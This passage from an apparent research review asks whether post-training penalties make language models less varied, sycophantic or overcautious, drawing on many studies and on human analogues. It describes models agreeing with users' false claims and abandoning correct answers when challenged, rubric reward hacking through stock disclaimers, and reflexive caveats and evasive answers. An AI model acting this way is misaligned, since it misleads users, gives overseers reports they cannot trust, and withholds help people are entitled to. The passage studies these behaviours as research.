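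SFT on human answers then moved the models towards the human level, whether they had started above or below it. After about 3,000 survey examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey were within 10% of that level. Training on fewer examples could move a model further away. The model that had started closest to the human level on the surveys rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one of them before it recovered.

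Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching chances can't exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where p is the human distribution and q the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. This fits the results from Olmo 3, where SFT on solutions from two models removed most of the variety and SFT on broader data brought some of it back. SFT makes a model's answers uniform when its examples are uniform, but it has no built-in tendency towards bland answers.

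### How much room is left for penalties?

Olmo 3's Instruct route lost 66 points of diversity, 28 of them during DPO and RLVR, the stages that penalize bad answers. If penalties caused all of the loss in those two stages, they would account for about two fifths of the total. The real share is probably smaller, because DPO also passes on raters' taste for familiar text and amplifies majorities. In the Think route, the same two stages had no net effect on diversity.

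Penalties could still have reduced Olmo 3's variety indirectly, through the models that produced its SFT examples. Those models, which included GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning. If harsh penalties made their outputs uniform, Olmo 3 could have learned that uniformity from the examples. Karouzos and colleagues measured only versions of Olmo 3, so their figures can't show whether this happened.

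At the optimum, a harsher penalty for bad answers doesn't favour one good answer over another, because the formula for comparing two answers contains only the rewards of those two. Lowering the reward of a bad third answer from −1 to −100 removes whatever probability that answer had left, and the other answers share it in proportion to what they already had.

A harsh penalty can also favour some kinds of answer over others if they fail less often. Suppose that unusual stories fail 5% of the time and ordinary ones 1%, and that a failed story scores −λ and any other story scores 1. Ordinary stories then score 0.04(1 + λ) more on average. If both kinds were equally common before training, then with a weak anchor to the original model (β = 0.05), unusual stories would make up 31% of the output at λ = 0, 17% at λ = 1 and less than 1% at λ = 5. With a stronger anchor (β = 1), they would still make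 up 44% at λ = 5, so the harsh penalty would reduce variety much less.

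## Are trained models less creative or only less varied?

People who call language models uncreative may mean that a single story is unoriginal, that one model keeps writing similar stories, or that models from different companies write similar stories. These are separate claims, and researchers test the last by pooling answers from many models, ideally with answers from people as a baseline. Someone who asks for one birthday poem would notice only a lack of originality, while a teacher marking thirty AI-written essays would notice that they resemble one another.

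### Original poems that readers don't prefer

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked three versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the base model and two that had gone through full post-training, for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Each version contributed five poems per topic. Crowdworkers made 720 pairwise comparisons in total, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

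The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. It never wrote the most pleasant one, and raters preferred its poem on one topic. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Raters could apparently recognise originality, but it hardly affected what they liked, so training on their preferences would do little to reward it.

This is a small study, and a contest measures the quality of a model's best poem rather than its typical one. Some of the base model's originality may also be accidental. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when both of their methods for making a model less predictable often produced broken stories.

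Studies disagree about whether post-training makes models' wording less novel. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) cites one in which professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models for new word combinations, and post-training lowered the models' scores considerably. It cites another in which post-training raised models' novelty above the average human's. It also cites warnings that such measures don't match experts' judgments of creativity.

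Blind ratings don't show that AI stories are worse than human ones either. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who had written them. The AI stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, and there was no significant difference on the other nine aspects.

The result depends heavily on who is reading, though. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing to 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI had only a prompt, the trained readers favoured passages by expert human writers about eightfold on writing quality. The general readers chose the AI passage 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. A company that collects preferences from general readers may therefore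 be training its model towards prose that trained readers dislike.

### How many different answers does one model give?

The evidence about variety is much stronger. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, gave 20 models 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and sampled ten answers to each. A classifier, which agreed with human labels 79% of the time, counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, with eight different people answering each one. Their answers were more varied than most models', even though the researchers all worked or studied at the same institution.

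Larger models were often less varied. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.66 different answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. But ten different answers are no use if they are all bad, so the benchmark also has a score that combines variety with quality:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $p$, the chance that the user asks for another answer, to 0.8. A model that gives the same 9-point answer ten times scores 2.0, while one that gives ten different 5-point answers scores 5. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of different answers, 6.74 out of ten, but scored only 2.81. The small Gemma model scored highest, at 4.63. So some, but not all, of the small models' extra variety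 consisted of poor answers.

Newer models are no more varied by default, but changing the prompt can bring back variety in them too. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, sampled 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 both averaged 2.8 different answers, and GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5. The team then trained a separate small model to write short guiding texts. With these added to the prompts, the same models and a smaller GPT gave between 18 and 32 different answers, and a judging model rated the answers slightly higher than before.

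West and Potts also tested unpredictability with hide-and-seek. The model picks one of seven hiding places, and a seeker who knows the model's probabilities searches the most likely one. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a perfectly unpredictable player gets about 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51. A version trained with SFT scored 6, and one also trained with DPO scored −30. DPO's penalties for rejected answers can't explain the drop that came with SFT, though they may have contributed to the further drop after DPO.

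### Do different models tell the same story?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

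Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for judging 0.8, because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about phone cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that contained different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they do show some more similarity than different ideas would produce. However, the lowest similarities Jiang and colleagues found between models are about what one would expect from different ideas.

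The best-known example has a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have been making that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team knows how often people would make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but discarded the responses because they suspected that most came from language models.

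D K and Hatzel do have a human baseline. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with two stories that people had posted within 15 minutes of each other, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. Annotators then read a story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. They judged each of 100 such sets twice.

| Story to match | The two candidates | More similar narrative |
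|---|---|---|
| By a model | Same model or a person | Same model, 100% |
| By a model | Another model or a person | Other model, 91% |
| By a model | Same model or another model | Same model, 89% |
| By a person | Another person or a model | Model, 73% |

Models' stories clearly resemble one another more than they resemble people's. But the third row suggests that each model's stories also have their own patterns, so "hivemind" is an exaggeration.

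The last row is the strangest, because people's stories were closer to a model's than to each other. It rests on only 11 sets, but in a much larger automated comparison using four leading models, GPT-5 chose the other person's story as the closer one only 6.8% of the time. D K and Hatzel attribute this to the models converging on an average narrative. In a circle of radius 1, the centre is at distance 1 from every point on the rim, while two random points on the rim are about 1.27 apart on average. Similarly, a story in the middle can be fairly close to everyone's, even though people's stories are far from each other.

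Giving models different identities doesn't make their writing as varied as people's. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers gave models the age, education, first language and other details of each human participant and asked for metaphors. The models' metaphors were less varied than those of every human group, and came close to human variety only when the text became less fluent.

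### Why can every story get better while the set gets worse?

Suppose a model knows ten plots and uses each 10% of the time. Readers rate the one about a family reunion 7.0 and the other nine 6.9. For every request, the model writes four stories, and training keeps the one with the highest rating. Training therefore keeps a reunion story whenever there is one among the four, which happens $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, of the time. If the model learns to use that plot that often and the process repeats, the reunion's share rises to 81% and then to 99.9%. The average rating rises from 6.91 to 7.0, and nine good plots almost disappear.

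No one penalised those nine plots heavily. They would disappear just as fast if readers rated them 0, because this kind of selection uses only the order of the ratings. Meta used a similar step, called rejection sampling, in Llama 3.1's post-training. Raters' taste for familiar text could determine which plot is selected.

Even if readers liked all ten plots equally, a reward model might score some higher than others, and training would then favour those for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about.

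### Do raters punish risky writing?

None of these comparisons varied a penalty. Nobody seems to have measured whether raters punish a failed unusual story more than they reward a successful one.

In West and Potts' contests, the base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them won its contest. Any training that maximises the average score will disfavour a risky style like this, which usually does badly and occasionally wins, even if failures and successes count equally.

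Raters may also be unable to agree on what is original. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated each of 100 texts. Their agreement was 0.232 for craft and 0.036 for originality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model could learn a little about craft from such ratings but almost nothing about originality, so training would not reward originality even if nothing penalized it.

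There is weak evidence that language models are biased against risky writing when they act as judges. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), language models compared a science-fiction passage by the experimental French writer Raymond Queneau with a more conventional AI rewrite. Without author labels, they chose the rewrite in 30 of 38 cases, and one criticized Queneau's version for feeling like parody. With the correct labels, they chose the rewrite in only 18 of 39. The comparison used only one passage, and the preference for the more conventional version was evidently not very firm.

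Rubrics for training models to write stories don't consistently favour safe writing. *POLARIS* (2026) grades predictability and cliché, among other things. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) penalises garbled text, dialogue that only sounds profound, and stories that drag on well past 2,000 words. The grader in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) is instructed to dislike clichés and to have no preference among themes, which should leave room for strong opinions. But its instructions also require logical coherence and say that any deviation must be clearly intentional, a test that conventional stories don't have to pass. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) introduces 13 criteria one by one and leaves originality until last, so that models don't sacrifice coherence for novelty.

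Outside fiction, some rubrics penalise very little. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from medical and science rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the weight, and checks for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. They point out that a model can satisfy some of the safety criteria with stock disclaimers. Under such a rubric, a model can learn to add empty caveats because they earn points, and it loses few points for its mistakes.

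An experiment by Albalak and colleagues comes closest to testing the penalty hypothesis. They used two methods to train the model that writes guiding texts. In one, a judge scored each text on five good qualities, such as being specific to the prompt. In the other, each text started with 100 points and lost 10 for each of three severe faults and 3 for each of four minor ones. Both methods also rewarded good and varied answers from the model that received the guiding text.

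The version with deductions led to fewer creative answers than the version without them. Out of 64 answers per prompt, 10.4 were good and differed from both the model's usual answers and one another, down from 16.1. Average quality was about the same. The researchers think the deductions discouraged faults without rewarding substance, so the guiding texts became clean and safe. When they added a direct reward for departing from the usual answers, the two versions led to similar numbers of creative answers, 22.8 and 21.5.

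Harshness can't be the reason for this result, because the deductions total only 42 points. A guiding text with every fault still kept 58% of its score, whereas scores could fall to zero in the version that scored good qualities. The experiment also used a judging model instead of human preferences, and it applied the deductions to the guiding text rather than the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that creativity declines when nothing rewards it than that heavy penalties suppress it.

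Jiang and colleagues' ratings could help test whether people punish risk. Each answer has 25 ratings, so researchers could compare unusual answers with conventional ones that have the same median rating. If raters punish failure more than they reward success, the unusual answers should get many more of the lowest ratings but only a few more of the highest.

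## Is agreeing with the user a way to avoid penalties?

Sycophancy means giving the answer a user seems to want instead of the answer that is best supported. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophancy only if the model gives the right answer when asked the same question neutrally. It treats flattery as a separate behaviour, since a model can praise users and still correct them.

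Preference training could teach a model to agree with users because raters like agreement and reward it, or because they dislike contradiction and mark it down. Marking down contradiction would make agreement a safe option, much like a refusal or a stock caveat. Sycophancy supports the penalty hypothesis only if raters do mark down contradiction.

### Why comparisons can't separate liking from punishment

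Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model could score agreement 1 and correction 0, or agreement 0 and correction −1. Both scorings fit the comparisons equally well and train the same model, because only the gap matters.

Adding a neutral answer to the comparison would help show whether raters like agreement or punish contradiction. This answer would give the relevant facts without endorsing or disputing the user's claim. If raters like agreement, the agreeing answer should beat the neutral one 73% of the time, and the neutral answer should tie with the correction. If they punish contradiction, the agreeing answer should tie with the neutral one, and the neutral answer should beat the correction 73% of the time. The neutral answer would have to be as useful as the others, since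 raters also dislike evasion.

Researchers could then train a model on each pattern. If all three kinds of answer start out equally likely and the KL anchor is weak, the model would almost always agree in the first case, and in the second it would agree about half the time and stay neutral the rest. Punishing contradiction should therefore make a model evasive as well as agreeable.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, have already collected much of the data needed for the first step. They had a language model grade answers from three human preference datasets on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation, with neutral in the middle. So far they have reported only how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. In Anthropic's comparisons, it was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9%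 of the time, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. On false claims about morality or personal conflicts, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much raters reward agreement therefore depends on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

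### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes this worse. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into agreeing and correcting ones. Let $p$ be the chance that the model agrees before training, and let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. Under the exact solution with a KL anchor, the chance of agreeing changes by

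$$\frac{p(1-p)(M_1-M_0)}{pM_1+(1-p)M_0}$$

Agreement rises exactly when $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. With a very strong anchor, the condition becomes that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

To trace the reward back to the raters, they take every pair of one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

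If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, $B$ equals the gap in average reward. If it describes them only roughly, $B$ has to be large enough to outweigh the error. $B$ can be positive even when raters don't enjoy flattery, because they may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is right. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

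As with the stock caveat, a slight preference among raters is enough to make agreement much more common. If raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that disagrees 55% of the time, whichever two answers they compare, then at β = 0.05 a model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training agrees with 93% afterwards.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

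$$c=\max\left(0,\ \beta\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.2, which brings agreement back to 20%. The paper proves that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model did, the corrected one is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. But the correction doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the paper doesn't train a model with the correction.

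To test the diagnosis, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with small public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so these reward models scored correction higher more often than not. Where agreement scored higher, picking the highest-scoring of several answers from another model made sycophancy more common. On the other prompts, it made sycophancy rarer. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, though, and may also have differed in tone.

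One of the paper's proofs is directly relevant to harsh penalties because it shows that a type of answer can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average reward if a few answers of that type lose very badly. Suppose 90% of corrections are polite and beat agreement 60% of the time, while 10% are rude and beat it only 1% of the time. Corrections then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.1 lower than agreement's.

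Here the formula above predicts the opposite of a timid model at any realistic setting, because $M_0$ is larger than $M_1$ unless β is above about 10, a hundred times the top of the usual range. With a weaker anchor (a lower β), the model drops the rude corrections and gives more of the polite ones. Severe penalties for some corrections should make a model sycophantic only if it can't produce the kind that raters accept, or if raters punish nearly every kind.

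### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

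OpenAI's account suggests that the model learned to agree because users liked agreement, more than to avoid penalties. The company doesn't mention a harsher penalty for mistakes, and the small group of users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it. The model also became effusive. If it had mainly learned to avoid thumbs-down votes, it would probably have shown at least some of the evasiveness that comes from being penalized for contradicting users.

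The evidence isn't conclusive, because a thumbs-down is a penalty and OpenAI doesn't say whether thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes had more influence. OpenAI could probably settle the question with its own data by checking whether responses that agree with users get extra thumbs-up votes or responses that contradict them get extra thumbs-down votes. This check is possible because votes, unlike comparisons, have a neutral baseline, which is no vote at all.

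The account also shows that reinforcement learning can restrain sycophancy, since the older reward signal apparently did so until the new one diluted it.

### Giving up a right answer

Withdrawing a correct answer as soon as the user objects looks much more like avoiding trouble. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. The user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model withdrew more answers than its base model did, even at equal levels of certainty. On the 20% of questions where they were most certain, the released models still withdrew 6% to 52% of their answers.

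Post-trained models gave in even more readily when the user named another option. They followed the user's wrong guess 61% to 100% of the time when it came as a reply to their own answer, compared with 12% to 52% when the same guess was in a single prompt with the question.

Preference training doesn't consistently increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3, an open model family, the SFT version gave in most often and DPO reduced this, while in OLMo 2 giving in became more common at every stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed effects across three tests and three model families. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The base models in that study often abandoned correct answers, but they faced up to four increasingly forceful objections, some with made-up justifications, rather than a bare expression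 of doubt.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on penalties. OLMo 3 withdrew 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. Half of its DPO pairs had a chosen answer from a large Qwen model and a rejected answer from a tiny one. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

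Training only on the chosen answers, with no rejected ones to push down, raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with rejected answers caused most of the increase under DPO. But the preference pairs didn't penalize contradicting the user. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time, and hardly any conversations in the data contained a user's factual objection.

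Blank and colleagues offer a different explanation, that DPO teaches whatever distinguishes the two models that wrote the answers, including habits that no single pair of answers displays. The large Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When they trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in predicted the result fairly well. Here, a model became more submissive during preference training although nobody had rewarded agreement or penalised disagreement.

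Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that the user's approval matters much. They told recent OpenAI and Anthropic models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models followed the user's false claim at similar rates in both cases. When a user and a more credible source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. They conclude that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. This is good evidence that the models don't calculate how the user will react. Raters' reactions could still have created the habit of agreeing during training, since a habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

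### Refusing to take a side

Evasion should also become more common if raters punish contradiction. The closest measurement comes from Yang and colleagues, who used about 3,000 requests for advice and scored indirectness as the share of answers that avoid direct guidance. Indirectness jumped during SFT in all three model families, and preference training added little or nothing. The models appear to have learned to be indirect by imitating example answers.

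As with Olmo 3's lost variety, penalties could still have contributed indirectly, through the commercial models that wrote some of the examples. The score also doesn't separate evasion from justified restraint, such as when an adviser avoids a direct answer because they don't know whether someone should leave their job.

### Favouring what is already in place

A model can also be cautious by recommending that things stay as they are. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of climate-related advice from 11 language models, on subjects such as cars, recipes, home heating and public policy. When researchers asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

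The study doesn't identify training penalties as the cause, and other causes are plausible. Models may favour existing plans because these have usually survived some scrutiny and stopping them has drawbacks. A user who describes a current plan may also seem to favour it, so the models' approval could be ordinary sycophancy. The models may also repeat what is common in their training text. They recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where such cars are common, than to users in Canada, although in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people bought them.

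A general reluctance to say yes can't explain the gap between old and new plans on its own, because it should affect both. Language models do seem to have such a reluctance. PsyPost reports on research in which models facing moral dilemmas endorsed inaction more often than people did, and leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. Asking a base model and its post-trained versions the Waterloo questions would at least show whether the preference for existing plans begins with post-training.

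### Can a model become too disagreeable?

Horn suspected that the reflexive caveats of recent models come from efforts to avoid sycophancy. The usual scores would not detect such a side effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure counts inappropriate agreement, so a model that disputed every claim would get a perfect score. Their grading scheme does label the opposite fault, strongly challenging a valid claim, as inappropriate pushback.

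In a related test, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad included questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and had a user or a reliable source suggest the right answer. Over all questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. Much of this apparent independence may be stubbornness, because Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from reliable sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and resisted them even when they would have corrected a mistake.

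Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. Across the frontier models, the reduction in sycophancy toward the user and the reduction in accepting these corrections had a correlation of 0.87.

Giving in to users and accepting valid corrections seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers and least to ordinary ones. The models then gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

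These experiments changed prompts and weights without retraining the models, so they don't show what a reward for disagreeing would do. They also measure whether a model accepts a correction, whereas Horn complained about models quibbling with statements they can already identify as true.

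## What do studies of organisations that punish error show, and does the comparison hold?

People who expect blame for mistakes often choose whatever they can most easily defend. The penalty hypothesis owes much of its appeal to this pattern, because a model that hedges and refuses resembles an employee who has learned to stay out of trouble. Most results from studies of students, managers, financial analysts and nurses support this view of people, with some important exceptions, but several of the mechanisms behind this behaviour have no counterpart in model training.

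### Exams that deduct marks

An exam that takes off marks for wrong answers is the closest human match to λ, with a blank in place of abstaining. The traditional deduction on a question with k options is 1/(k − 1), which makes a blind guess worth nothing on average:

$$\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1}=0$$

With five options, λ is 0.25, so answering raises the expected score of anyone who is more than 20% sure. A student who can rule out one option is 25% sure and gains an average of 0.06 points by guessing. A student who has narrowed the choice to two options gains an average of 0.375. Under this rule, leaving a question blank never has a higher expected score than guessing.

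*A little bias goes a long way* reports that people tend to skip more questions than is good for their score when they lose marks for wrong answers. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, volunteers took practice questions from an American history test. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question, much as models trained at λ = 0 hardly ever abstain. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew just as much and were just as confident. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

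Rewarding blank answers has a similar effect to penalising wrong ones. *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) used about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a blank earned partial credit on half of the questions and scored the same as a wrong answer on the other half. (If a blank earns a fifth of a point, λ is again 0.25.) Here too, women were less willing to guess. But Iriberri and Rey-Biel name risk aversion as the main reason, so the two studies differ on how much of the caution it explains.

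Chile's national university entrance exam used to penalise wrong answers. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that removing the penalty shrank a large gap between women and men in how many questions they skipped. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates, and some very capable women had apparently been skipping questions they could have answered. The rule changed for everyone at once, so the study compares years rather than randomised groups, but the exam was real and the stakes were high.

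An experiment in Spain found no such harm. More than 500 economics students took an exam in which some questions, chosen at random for each student, carried a deduction. According to *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, women did better than men both with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on the questions with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently from the others but didn't score worse overall.

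Penalties also clearly benefit the examiner. In *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) estimated how students decide what to answer in Turkey's university entrance exam. They conclude that deducting points for wrong answers reduces guessing and makes the exam considerably more accurate. It disadvantages people who dislike risk, among them women and high-ability students, but only by a few points. In the simulations of *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, the best penalty is relatively high, because lucky guesses distort the results more than excessive caution does. Someone who relies on a chatbot is in much the same position as the examiner, because if the model guesses at everything, the user has little way to tell which answers are reliable.

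Giving credit for partial knowledge can also reduce blanks. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they know to be wrong, which narrows down the possible answers as a useful hedge does. Compared with ordinary deductions, this reduced the share of students who left at least one question blank by an average of 28.3%, according to *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*. It also reduced anxiety, but grades were no higher on average.

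Students and models seem to hold back for different reasons. Many students skip questions when the penalty λ is 0.25, even though a guess would raise their expected score. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score regardless of risk, and the models in the penalty experiments rarely or never abstained at a slightly higher λ of 0.33. Models can become overcautious too, but this happens when training overshoots the threshold, typically at much harsher penalties.

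### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Office decisions can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so researchers have to ask people whether they chose the safe option on purpose. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. It defined a decision as defensive when a manager passes over the best option for the organisation and picks another that protects the manager from possible consequences. Managers were asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component, and the average was 2.5. Four fifths reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

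Eight questions measured how each manager's team dealt with failure, for example whether its first response to an error was to look for the person responsible. Managers whose teams dealt with failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). Managers who felt able to speak up to their superiors also reported fewer, but the link was weaker (−0.15). Adding these two measures to a regression that already included job satisfaction, age and other factors raised the share of variation explained from 7.7% to 13.3%. So a blaming team makes some difference, but most of the variation has other sources.

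Even that link may not be causal. The managers described both their teams and their own decisions in the same questionnaire, and someone who decides defensively may blame the team for it. Artinger and colleagues say an experiment would be needed to settle this. They also think the true number of defensive decisions is higher than reported, partly because superiors had to pass the invitation to take part down the hierarchy, and those with something to hide may not have done so.

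About 35% of the managers' own examples were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to superiors. One manager expected a senior colleague to harm the team but left the colleague in place to avoid a confrontation. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Asked about causes in general, 11% of participants said that people are afraid, mostly referring to other people, but none of the examples described anyone as overly afraid. Much of what looks like fear of error may therefore be reluctance to upset somebody. In a chatbot, agreeing with the user is a closer equivalent to this than saying "I don't know".

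Defensive behaviour can also mean doing too much. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of American doctors reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering scans and antibiotics that patients didn't need. They also describe a fund manager who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying, which is safe for the manager but risky for the company. A chatbot that adds five unnecessary warnings to an answer is more like these doctors than like a student who leaves a question blank.

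Battini and Decarolis describe in *Defensive Administration* how officials can protect themselves by doing nothing. Good intentions may do little to prevent such defensive behaviour. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) surveyed 144 German public financial managers and found no significant direct link between their motivation to serve the public and how defensively they made decisions.

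### When a bold forecast costs a job

Researchers can compare financial analysts' earnings forecasts with companies' actual earnings, which lets them separate the punishment for being wrong from the punishment for being different. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, with accuracy held constant, over forecasts that departed from the consensus. Consistent with this, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

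If the bolder of two equally accurate analysts is more likely to lose their job, the employer is penalising departure from the consensus, not just error. The closest match in preference training is raters' preference for familiar text, which lowers the score of an unusual answer even when it is as good as a familiar one.

Employers don't punish every departure from the consensus, though. A later study, *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003), found that relatively accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm, so analysts were held accountable for accuracy. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when an analyst's own firm was underwriting the shares of the company they covered, meaning that it helped to sell them. These analysts had a reason to leave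 the consensus in whichever direction pleased their employer, which is closer to sycophancy than to blandness.

Both studies are observational. Researchers cannot randomly assign analysts to make bold forecasts, and analysts who make them may differ from their colleagues in other ways that employers dislike.

### Paying for late success and forgiving early failure

New ideas usually fail at first, so a worker who is punished for every failure has little reason to try them. The economist Gustavo Manso modelled this in 2011. In his model, a worker can use a method with a known success rate or try a new one that is probably worse but might be much better. What the worker learns from trying the new method is useful later.

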